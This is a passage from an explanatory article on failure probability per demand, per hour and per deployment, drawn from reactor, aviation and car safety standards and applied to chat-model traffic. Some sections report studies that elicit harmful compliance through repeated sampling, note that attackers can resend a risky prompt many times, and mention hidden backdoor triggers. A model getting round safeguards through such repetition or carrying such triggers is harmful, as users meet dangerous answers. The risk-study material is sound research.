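# AI failure probability per query, per operating hour and per deployment

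## What do failure per demand, per hour and per deployment measure?

Reliability engineers estimate how often systems fail in use. They commonly express this as the chance of failure each time a system has to act, the number of failures per hour of operation, or the chance of failure over the whole time in service. These figures can differ by many powers of ten for the same machine, so a "one in a million" failure probability means little unless the reader knows whether it is per demand, per hour or per deployment. Engineers developed the measures for systems such as reactors, aircraft and telephone exchanges. Researchers now apply them to language models, the AI systems that answer questions in chat services and, as agents, carry out longer tasks on their own.

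At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Britain, a software-based protection system watches the reactor and shuts it down when something goes wrong. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, report that this system had to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when the plant needed it. Take a guard that exactly meets this figure, and assume that alarms come once a year and that the guard serves for 40 years. It then misses one alarm in about 8.8 million hours. Move the same guard to a plant with ten alarms a year, and two of its three figures change:

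| | One alarm a year | Ten alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing a given alarm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Missed alarms per hour | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance of at least one miss in 40 years | 3.9% | 33% |

The per-demand figure in the top row stays the same because it doesn't depend on how often alarms occur. The per-hour and per-deployment figures in the other two rows depend on both the quality of the guard and the circumstances of the plant.

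### Demands, exposure and the operational profile

A *demand* is one occasion on which a system has to do its job, such as an alarm for the guard or a user's request to a chat model. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which failures are counted, in demands, hours, runs or users. A *dangerous failure* is one that can lead to harm rather than just a nuisance. The guard fails dangerously if it stays silent in an emergency, but if it shuts down a healthy reactor, the main result is usually lost power.

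What counts as one demand is partly a matter of choice. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, ask for a unit of execution that can sensibly be judged as correct or incorrect. This leaves several options for language models. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes that a single prompt and its answer may be a suitable unit for a narrow service, but resolving a billing dispute can take several turns, and the assessor then also needs a rule for customers who give up halfway. For teams of models, *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) takes one complete input to the whole workflow as the demand. The choice changes the measured failure rate, so a conversation with nine good answers and one bad one counts as one failure in ten demands if each message is a demand,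 but one failure in one demand if the whole conversation is.

The *operational profile* is the set of frequencies with which different kinds of demand occur in actual use. It enters the definition of the *per-demand failure probability*, or pfd, directly. Let P(x) be the probability that the next demand is x, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails dangerously on x and 0 if it does not. Then

pfd = Σ P(x) F(x),

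which adds up the probabilities of all the demands on which the system fails. A pfd therefore describes a system together with its users. Zhao cites a case from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*: OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble the easier test nine times in ten would get a wrong answer to 12.7% of them. With the proportions reversed, the same model would be wrong 41.2% of the time.

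For the same reason, the number of bugs in a program is a poor guide to how often it fails. In a 1984 study of nine large IBM products, as retold by Zhao, about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

### Bernoulli and Poisson processes

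The simplest model of a system that answers demands is a *Bernoulli process*, a series of independent trials, such as repeated coin tosses, that each end in success or failure, with the same probability of failure every time. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* notes that analysts have used the model successfully for the software that protects British nuclear plants. The model ignores time, so a thousand alarms bring the same expected number of misses whether they come within a week or over a century.

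The Bernoulli model applies only if the analyst can define a trial with a known starting state and a definite outcome, and if earlier trials don't affect later ones (Ladkin, 2022, *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*). In practice, this usually means resetting the software before each trial. Separate conversations with a chat model come fairly close to meeting these conditions if each starts with an empty memory, but later turns in a long conversation don't, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input.

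Some systems run continuously instead of responding to separate demands. A flight control computer reads its sensors in an endless cycle, and each reading closely resembles the last, so counting readings as separate trials would be misleading. Engineers instead treat failures as points in time. In a *Poisson process*, the simplest model of this kind, the chance of a failure in any very short interval is the length of the interval multiplied by a constant, the *failure rate* λ. A constant rate is a strong assumption, because it implies that a million copies of a program running for an hour each provide evidence as good as one copy running for a million hours. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that the short runs give no assurance that any copy will last two hours, which is a reasonable objection for software that accumulates state as it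 runs.

Which model to use depends on what causes the failures. Strigini and Littlewood recommend counting in whatever unit makes the failure rate roughly constant. If a procedure's running time doesn't affect whether it fails, the natural unit is the run. One device may need counts both per demand and over time. Ladkin discusses an emergency shutdown device that can miss a real trigger, which is counted per demand, or fire without a trigger, which can happen at any moment and is therefore counted over time.

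The two counts also differ because a probability is a number between 0 and 1 with no unit, whereas a rate has no upper limit and its value depends on its unit. If a chat service answers 2.5 billion messages a day, the volume OpenAI gave for ChatGPT in mid-2025, and fails on one in a billion, its failure rate is 2.5 a day, or about 0.1 an hour. The daily figure is too large to be a probability. The phrase "probability per hour" blurs this difference. The chance of at least one failure in an hour is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the hourly rate. This is close to λ when λ is small, but at two failures an hour it is 86%.

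IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has a measure called PFH. According to a note to the 2010 definition, which *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces, PFH means an average frequency of dangerous failures, and "probability of dangerous failure per hour" is not a term of the standard. That phrase still appears as a column heading in Part 7 of the same edition, in the table that Daniels and Tudor reprint. The standard's measure for rarely used protection, PFDavg, is the average probability that the protection is out of action when a demand arrives. It can be confused with a pfd, which also covers a program that is running but gives the wrong response.

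### Can deterministic software fail at random?

A *random failure*, in the standard's terms, comes from hardware that breaks or wears out at an unpredictable moment. A *systematic failure* comes from a design fault, which every copy of the system shares. All software failures are systematic, and some engineers conclude that probability does not apply to software. Daniels and Tudor argue that software does not suffer corrosion, fatigue or fungus, so its reliability is either 1 or 0. In one of their examples, a program with a 16-bit counter runs correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. In another, a program that mishandles 29 February is started on 1 March 2016 and runs for 35,040 hours without failing, then fails on 29 February 2020. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, also does not assign a program a failure rate based on how carefully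 its developers worked.

Strigini and Littlewood had answered the general objection 25 years earlier. A fault is "systematic" in that a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until someone repairs the fault. But predicting when failures will happen in service would require knowing which inputs will arrive and which untried inputs will trigger a failure. Both are uncertain even if the program is deterministic, and the pfd expresses that uncertainty.

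In the counter example, Ladkin points out that the runs depended on one another because the counter kept climbing, so they never formed a Bernoulli process. Resetting the counter before each run would have made them independent. In the other example, the date is an input, and no statistical model gives much confidence about an input that the program has never received. The theory therefore survives both examples, but a practical concern remains. Someone must realise that the counter or the date matters before they can reset the counter or test the date, and Daniels and Tudor doubt that people find all such dependencies in time.

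Language models are random in a more literal sense. At each step a model computes a probability for every possible next word fragment, and the software then draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer now and a bad one later. Operators can make the software always take the most likely fragment by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but answers still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to server load, which depends on other people's requests and isn't visible to the user. The number of requests in a batch changes the order in which the chips add up numbers, which changes the rounding and can change the answer.

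The definition of the pfd still holds, but F(x) becomes a probability for each prompt instead of a 0 or 1. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. Testing a prompt only once can therefore miss failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each without random sampling. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it complied at least once with 74.0%.

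That second figure is a share of requests, and the share of harmful answers may be tiny. It also depends on the *grader*, the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Here the grader was another language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag nearly two thirds of the requests even if every answer were harmless. Its error rate was probably lower, since Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% on the same test.

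### Two meanings of "per deployment"

"The probability of failure per deployment" has two meanings. One is the chance of at least one failure of a stated kind over the whole exposure of a model version, across all its users and copies. This *deployment probability* grows with use, and the bottom row of the guard's table is an example.

The other is the chance that the released system contains a certain flaw at all. Sizewell B has a second, hard-wired protection system, so simple that its engineers might plausibly have claimed it had no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby ask whether such systems are "perfect", meaning that they will never fail critically however long they run. A system is either perfect or not, but we may not know which. To express that uncertainty as a probability, they suggest imagining all the programs that the same development process might have produced. The probability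 of imperfection is the chance that the process produces one with a fault.

Two imagined services show how much the two meanings can differ. Both have a 1% chance of at least one dangerous failure in their first million demands. In the first service, every demand carries the same small, independent risk, so the chance of at least one failure passes 99.99% by the billionth demand. In the second, 1% is the chance that the developers released a model with a particular flaw, which is the only possible source of danger and would cause a failure well within a million demands. The chance of failure is therefore still 1% after a billion demands, but if the flaw is present, every copy of the model has it.

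The two meanings are related when the goal is a whole service life without failure. A perfect system never fails, so the chance of a failure-free life is at least the probability that the system is perfect. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* gives assessing that chance as one use of the probability of perfection. Few language models could be considered perfect overall, because so many prompts carry a small risk of a bad answer. It makes more sense to ask whether a model is free of a single named flaw, such as a hidden trigger that a malicious developer has planted.

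### Reliability, safety and security

Each of these measures can count any type of failure, and the type counted determines whether it measures reliability or safety. Strigini and Littlewood treat safety as reliability against one class of failures, the harmful ones. In their example, the operators of a telephone exchange may accept occasional dropped calls but want a far stricter target for the loss of the whole exchange, which would cut off emergency calls. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe that a reliable system is still unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, while a system that often breaks down into a harmless state is safe, though unreliable.

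Security differs from both because it involves an opponent. The pfd weights each demand by how often it occurs in ordinary use, but attackers, as Zhao notes, choose their inputs in response to the defences they meet. An attacker who finds a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer can send it 10,000 times and have a 63% chance of getting at least one, however rarely other users send that prompt.

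## How do safety standards set a target for each measure?

IEC 61508 states its targets as PFDavg (the chance of being out of action) for protection that rarely has to act, and as PFH (dangerous failures per hour) for functions that work often or all the time. Both measures sort safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), from SIL 1, the most lenient, to SIL 4. A safety function is a single protective task, such as opening a valve when the pressure gets too high. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the bands from the 2010 edition:

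| Level | PFDavg, for rarely used protection | PFH, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |

Each band includes its lower edge but not its upper one, so a PFDavg of exactly 1 in 1,000 belongs to SIL 2. The standard has no SIL 0, and protection that fails on at least one demand in ten doesn't qualify as a safety function.

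Under SIL 4, a supplier may not claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ per demand or a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, however good the design. The committee that wrote the standard considered these figures roughly the best that complex systems, such as programmable electronics, could achieve, and accepted that a simpler device might do better. Rates this low are also hard to support with evidence, because 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in about 114,000 years of operation, far more than systems in this class generally accumulate.

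### Low demand, high demand and continuous use

How often the function has to act determines which column applies. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) describes the three modes in IEC 61511, a related standard for process industries such as oil and chemicals. A *low-demand* function acts only on demand, no more than once a year. A *high-demand* function also acts only on demand, but more than once a year. A *continuous* function is always acting to keep the process safe as part of normal operation.

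Different industries tend towards different demand modes. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* explains that in a chemical plant, an ordinary control system runs the process and a separate safety system steps in if it fails, so the safety system is usually low-demand. Machine builders often put the safety functions into the control system itself, where they operate continuously. Railway signalling is also continuous, because every signal and every set of points must be right for trains to run. Some equipment, such as a fire pump, needs two measures. The PFDavg covers whether the pump starts when the alarm sounds, and a second probability covers whether it then keeps running for the minimum time required.

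Low-demand and continuous functions need separate measures because their failures have different effects. If a low-demand guard breaks, nothing happens until the next demand, and the fault may stay hidden for months. The relevant measure is therefore the probability that the guard is already broken when needed. A failure in a continuous function may cause an accident at once, so its measure is how often it fails.

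### How testing determines PFDavg

Suppose that a part develops hidden faults at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that technicians test it every τ hours and repair any fault they find. Just after a test, the probability that the part is broken is zero. After a further t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. It climbs to about λτ just before the next test and then drops back to zero, so a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw. PFDavg is the average height of a tooth:

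PFDavg ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2.

The factor of one half appears because a part that breaks between two tests breaks, on average, midway between them and then stays broken for τ/2 hours.

A part with λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour that is tested once a year (every 8,760 hours) has a PFDavg of 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 8.8 × 10⁻³, which is in SIL 2. Testing the same part monthly would lower its PFDavg to 7.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is in SIL 3.

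This calculation assumes that the test finds every fault and takes no time. If the test puts the part out of service while the plant keeps running, the PFDavg increases by the length of the test divided by τ. Eight hours of testing a year would raise the PFDavg to 9.7 × 10⁻³, and twelve hours would raise it into the SIL 1 range.

The hourly measure gives a different result for the same part. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Calculation of PFH* shows that, for a single part, PFH is the probability of a hidden failure between two tests divided by the time between them. This equals (1 − e^(−λτ))/τ, which is very nearly λ. The part's PFH is therefore 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in SIL 1, and testing more often does not improve it.

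### Why the hourly measure takes over

For rarely used protection, the accident rate is the demand rate multiplied by PFDavg. With one demand a year, the part tested yearly would allow 0.0088 accidents a year, or one in about 114 years. With 100 demands a year, the same multiplication gives 0.88 accidents a year.

The accident rate can't be that high, because the part breaks only 0.018 times a year, or once in 57 years. The multiplication counts every demand that would arrive while the part is broken. A broken part waits half a year on average for its next test, and about 50 demands arrive in that time. But the first missed demand already causes the accident and exposes the fault. If the operators then repair the part, it will be working when the other 49 demands arrive.

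The frequency of accidents therefore can't exceed the frequency of failures, which is what PFH measures. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters*, a chip maker's guide for product developers, quotes an approximation that covers both situations. For a demand rate D, the accident frequency is

λ(1 − e^(−Dτ/2)).

When demands are rare, this is close to Dλτ/2, the demand rate times PFDavg. When they are frequent, it levels off at λ. For the part in the example, the two calculations compare as follows:

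| Demands a year | Accidents a year, from demand rate × PFDavg | Accidents a year, from the combined formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00088 | 0.00085 |
| 1 | 0.0088 | 0.0069 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.018 |

In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) analysed a two-channel system and found that the usual formulas for the probability of failure on demand remain usable as demands become more frequent, but grow "exceedingly conservative".

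Too much caution can lead to an impractical number of tests, though, as a case worked out by Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee shows. When a process plant has to release gas, a drum collects it and an outlet must open to let it reach the flare and burn. An electronic safety function opens the outlet, and if the electronics fail, a mechanical device opens it at a slightly higher pressure. The limit is one accident in 10,000 years. With two demands a year, the electronic function needs an average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) of 5 × 10⁻³, which, given the failure rates of its parts, requires 3.6 tests a year. With 20 demands a year, it needs a PFDavg of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 36 tests. If the limit were then one accident in 100,000 years, it would need 359 tests a year. Lundteigen and colleagues consider this unrealistic and add that so many tests would wear out the equipment. They would rather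 give some credit for each real demand that the function handles correctly, since it also shows that the parts work.

Switching to the hourly measure removes the demand rate from the calculation, but it can also change whether a design passes. The figures in the case imply that the mechanical backup fails 1 time in 100, so the electronic function is allowed to fail 0.01 times a year. Its parts fail about 0.036 times a year, so the design fails the hourly measure however often it is tested. With two demands and 3.6 tests a year, it passes the per-demand measure. That pass is sound because technicians would find most faults before a demand occurred.

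### Is once a year the right boundary?

Lundteigen and Rausand ask their students to discuss this question. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, writes that the distinction between low and high demand "seems somewhat arbitrary". He derives a single expression for average PFD that depends on the demand rate and treats each demand as a test of the equipment. He thinks engineers should use either this average PFD or the rate of demands that occur while the system is broken, for both low-demand and high-demand systems. PFH would then be useful mainly for continuous operation.

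The present boundary has some merit because it is near the demand rate at which the two columns agree. Analog Devices gives that rate as one demand per 10,000 hours, or roughly one a year. A PFDavg of 10⁻² multiplied by 10⁻⁴ demands per hour is 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, and every other limit in the first column converts to the one beside it in the same way.

The two columns can still give the same part different levels. They give it the same level when its PFDavg is 10,000 hours times its failure rate λ. Because PFDavg is λτ/2, this happens when the test interval τ is 20,000 hours, or a little over two years. A part that technicians test more often than that looks better in the low-demand column, as the yearly-tested part did.

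The 1998 edition of IEC 61508 also counted a function as high-demand if demands came more than twice as often as tests. This threshold makes sense because demand rate times PFDavg equals λ at exactly two demands per test interval. Above that, the multiplication gives more accidents than failures. In the example with yearly tests, the threshold is two demands a year.

The boundary at one demand a year also affects what a plant has to build. Under IEC 61511, a SIL 2 function in high-demand or continuous mode must keep working after one hardware fault, which in practice means installing duplicate parts, but a low-demand SIL 2 function does not have to. One extra demand a year can therefore require a plant to add a second sensor and a second valve, even though the accident frequency in the combined formula rises smoothly across the boundary. Hokstad's objection seems right on this point. IEC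 61511 reduces this abrupt change only by allowing either measure in high-demand mode, and it gives no guidance on choosing between them.

### Out of action or wrong?

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* raises a separate objection about software. It argues that PFDavg, which the standard defines as a mean *unavailability*, is a different quantity from the per-demand failure probability, the pfd. A program that restarts after each demand and is always ready before the next one is never unavailable, so its PFDavg is zero. Yet it may give the wrong response to one demand in a hundred, which makes its pfd 0.01. On this argument, the two figures can't strictly be compared, and a pfd measured in tests does not place a program in the first column of the SIL table.

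However, according to one of the standard's notes, two kinds of failure contribute to PFDavg: hidden faults that have developed since the last test, and "genuine on demand failures", which are caused by the demands themselves and have their own probability per demand. If a wrong response to an unusual input is a failure of the second kind, a program's PFDavg would equal its pfd rather than zero. The essay reproduces this note but bases its argument on the main definition and on a textbook by Marvin Rausand, which equates PFDavg with the share of time that an item can't do its job. A supplier who quotes a PFDavg for software could therefore mean either this share of time or the probability of failure per demand.

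Whichever reading is correct, λτ/2 can't describe a design fault. Testing and repairing a worn valve returns it to good condition, so frequent tests keep its average probability of failure on demand low. A program that passes the same test every week still contains any fault it shipped with, so weekly testing makes it no more reliable than yearly testing. A language model that gives a dangerous answer while running normally has the same kind of problem. The hourly measure, PFH, avoids the ambiguity because in a Poisson process it equals the failure rate λ, whether the failures come from hardware or software.

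### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators state their best-known target per flight hour. In a large passenger aircraft, a *catastrophic failure condition* is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its average probability must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition, which could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and 10⁻⁵ for a major condition, which might cause injuries.

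In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces these numbers to Concorde. It reports that in the 1960s the British regulator put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused 10% of these accidents. All the systems of a new aircraft together should therefore cause no more than one severe accident in ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.

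To check a design against that budget, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the regulator came to see as onerous and somewhat impractical. It therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the budget, or 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the same derivation in its guidance, which appears alongside *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, and says the figure of 100 was "assumed, arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers since.

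The target is a share of an accident rate from the 1960s, and it depends on the count of 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft. If an aircraft had 1,000, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause severe accidents at ten times the budgeted rate, as often as all causes together did when the regulator made its estimate. The FAA warns that the numbers are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It keeps them because aircraft designed with both the numbers and engineering judgement have proved acceptably safe in service.

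The number is based on a requirement that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable", which both regulators explain as not expected to happen in the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. The hourly average is likewise the number of times the condition is predicted to occur over the operating life of all those aircraft, divided by the total hours they are expected to fly.

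A failure condition can meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and still be too likely to fit the verbal definition. A successful aircraft type with 5,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours would fly 300 million hours in all. One failure condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour would be expected to occur 0.3 times in those hours, which means a 26% chance that it occurs at least once. A hundred such conditions would be expected to cause 30 accidents. The FAA therefore treats a low calculated probability as only part of the evidence. If experience shows that a condition can occur, a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough. However, because data on component failures are imprecise, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

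Flight hours would be a misleading unit for a failure that can happen only at one point in a flight, such as landing. Averaging its probability over a ten-hour flight would make it look ten times smaller, although the aircraft still lands only once. In such cases, the FAA therefore applies the hourly limit to the whole flight, as if it had lasted one hour, which in effect makes the limit a per-demand target. Similarly, for a system that protects against an outside event, such as a cargo fire, the analysis combines the probability of the event with the probability that the system fails.

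Aviation regulators require that no single failure lead to a catastrophic condition, almost regardless of how unlikely that failure is. Engineers therefore usually reach the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour by multiplying the probabilities of several failures, which they have to show are independent. The FAA also limits how probable a hidden fault may be. In one of its examples, a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is catastrophic only if another part has already failed unnoticed. The second part fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and can go unchecked for 1,000 hours, so the probability that it has already failed reaches 4 × 10⁻³ by the end of that period. (This is the peak value, λτ. PFDavg would use the average, which is half as large.) Together the two failures come to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target, but the FAA still rejects the combination because the hidden fault's probability is above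 1 in 1,000.

The numerical targets apply only to what the FAA calls "statistically controllable" hazards. For systems too complex to test in every possible state, the FAA instead recommends development assurance, a process of specifying, reviewing and testing that becomes stricter as the possible consequences get worse. An aircraft that meets the 10⁻⁹ target may therefore contain software whose failure rate no one has calculated.

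Aviation's limit for a catastrophic condition is the same number as the lowest figure anyone can claim under IEC 61508, but the IEC figure covers the failure of one safety function, while the aviation limit covers an outcome for the whole aircraft. That outcome may take failures in several systems, so a designer can meet the aviation limit with two independent systems that are each far less reliable than SIL 4 requires.

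### Reactors and cars

Nuclear regulators commonly count per *reactor-year*, one reactor operating for one year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for a large early release of radioactive material. The core-damage benchmark is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, but it covers the whole plant rather than one safety function. Four hundred reactors that exactly met it would average one damaged core every 25 years.

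A plant-wide target of this kind also sets the targets for individual guards. If a guard misses 1 alarm in 1,000, alarms come once a year, and every missed alarm damages the core, the core damage rate is 10⁻³ a year, ten times the benchmark. Adding a second, independent guard that misses 1 alarm in 10 would lower the rate to the benchmark.

Carmakers use an hourly measure. ISO 26262, the safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, has its own levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, and treats all safety functions as high-demand or continuous. For ASIL D, the strictest level, which can apply to functions such as steering and braking, random hardware faults should violate a given safety goal less than once in 100 million hours of operation, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. For ASIL C, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. As in aviation, these limits exclude software design faults, which the standard addresses through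 requirements on the development process. The limits apply to each vehicle's operating hours, however many vehicles the maker sells. If a million cars each ran for 400 hours a year at exactly the ASIL D limit, about four of them would have such a failure every year.

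## How does a tiny per-query rate become a near-certain event?

A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, take more than six years to reach 2.5 billion hours of driving. A large chat service can receive that many messages in one day, so a failure that is very unlikely in any one message may still be very likely to happen somewhere in the service.

Suppose that each message fails with probability p, independently of the others. One message goes well with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure in n messages is what remains:

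1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. The chance of at least one failure therefore depends only on np, the expected number of failures. A service with a thousand times the traffic needs a per-query failure probability a thousand times lower to have the same risk.

The chance of at least one failure is 1% at 0.01 expected failures, 63% at one, 95% at three and 99% at 4.6. Reaching 99% therefore takes about 460 times as many messages as reaching 1%. If each message has a 10⁻¹² chance of failure and users send 2.5 billion messages a day, that chance reaches 1% after four days, 50% after nine months and 99% after five years.

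### A service with 2.5 billion messages a day

The figure of 2.5 billion daily messages comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists. It covers consumer use up to July 2025 and excludes business and education accounts. The United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, gives the rate as roughly 29,000 messages a second from more than 700 million weekly users.

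More recent announcements count users instead of messages. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and announced 1.2 billion that September. A person with several accounts or browsers may count more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. If messages per weekly user had stayed the same, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion messages a day. The true volume could be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

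The table uses the 2025 volume of 912.5 billion messages a year. Each row lowers p by a factor of ten, so even if traffic doubled or tripled, the results would shift by less than one row.

| Failure probability per message | Expected failures a day | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 250,000 | 91 million | >99.99% | >99.99% |
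| 10⁻⁵ | 25,000 | 9.1 million | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,500 | 912,500 | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 250 | 91,250 | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 25 | 9,125 | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 | 912.5 | 92% | >99.99% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.25 | 91 | 22% | >99.99% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.025 | 9.1 | 2.5% | 99.99% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0025 | 0.91 | 0.25% | 60% |
| 10⁻¹³ | 0.00025 | 0.091 | 0.025% | 8.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000025 | 0.0091 | 0.0025% | 0.9% |

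At one failure in a trillion messages, the service would average slightly less than one failure a year, but the chance of at least one in a year is still about 60%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require p to be about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about one failure per century at this volume.

The top two rows give the limits of the per-demand failure band for SIL 4, the strictest level in IEC 61508. A chat service in that band would fail between 25,000 and 250,000 times a day. A reactor protection system that misses 1 alarm in 100,000 and receives one alarm a year would miss one every 100,000 years on average.

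An individual user faces very little of this risk. The average weekly user in mid-2025 sent about 25 messages a week, or 1,300 a year. At p = 10⁻⁹, that user has about a 1 in 770,000 chance of encountering a failure in a year, although the service as a whole has at least one on most days.

### When to use the chance and when to use the count

The chance of at least one failure is the useful number for a harm that must never happen. Jones and colleagues use it for requests such as instructions for making chlorine gas, because a single failure can be catastrophic. For harms that recur, it soon stops being informative. In the table, services with p = 10⁻⁴ and p = 10⁻⁸ both have a daily chance of at least one failure above 99.99%, but the first fails 10,000 times as often.

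The expected count shows that difference and lets an operator work out costs. *RADE* (2026), a framework for comparing language-model systems by cost and benefit, assigns each class of failure its own probability per request and separates failures whose consequences can be priced from those whose consequences cannot. If a wrong answer about a refund costs $20 to correct and occurs once in 10,000 messages, it adds 0.2 cents to the average cost of a message, or $5 million a day in the running example. Halving the failure probability would save $2.5 million a day but leave the chance of at least one failure practically unchanged.

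Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also multiplies the number of queries by the failure probability, and calls the result a first-order approximation that assumes independent queries. The expected count is valid without that assumption, because averages add up even when failures come in clusters, but the formula for the chance of at least one failure relies on it and can greatly overestimate that chance when many failures share a cause.

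### Queries of unequal risk

Real messages differ greatly in how likely they are to go wrong. If they remain independent, the chance that all of them go well is the product of their separate chances. The chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≈ 1 − e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)).

The sum in the exponent is n times the average risk, so the earlier formula still works as an approximation if each risk is small and p is the average over all messages. Using the risk of a typical message for p can be very misleading.

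Suppose that one message in a million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and that every other message has a 10⁻¹¹ chance. If the service receives 2.5 billion messages a day, the 2,500 risky ones cause an average of 2.5 failures a day and the rest cause 0.025. The risky messages therefore cause 99% of the failures, and the average failure rate is about 10⁻⁹ per message. An engineer who drew 10,000 messages at random would have a 99% chance of finding no risky ones. If the operator identified and blocked all the risky messages, the failure rate would fall about a hundredfold.

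Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the queries most likely to produce a bad answer. But in their simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries about dangerous substances, the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high probability of a bad answer. For instance, 100,000 queries that each carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of failure give ten expected failures and a chance above 99.99% of at least one. Blocking the few riskiest queries would do little to reduce the aggregate risk in such a deployment.

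The average also has to reflect the service's actual traffic. Broadwater tested models on 90 prompts chosen for their relevance to safety and security, and gave each prompt equal weight. One small model, Gemma 3N, gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time. Applied to 2.5 billion daily messages, that rate would give 134 million harmful answers a day, but only if every message resembled the test prompts. If one message in 10,000 resembled them and the rest were harmless, the count would be about 13,400 a day.

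### Whose hour?

Multiplying a failure probability per message by the number of messages per hour, about 104 million in the running example, gives a failure rate per hour.

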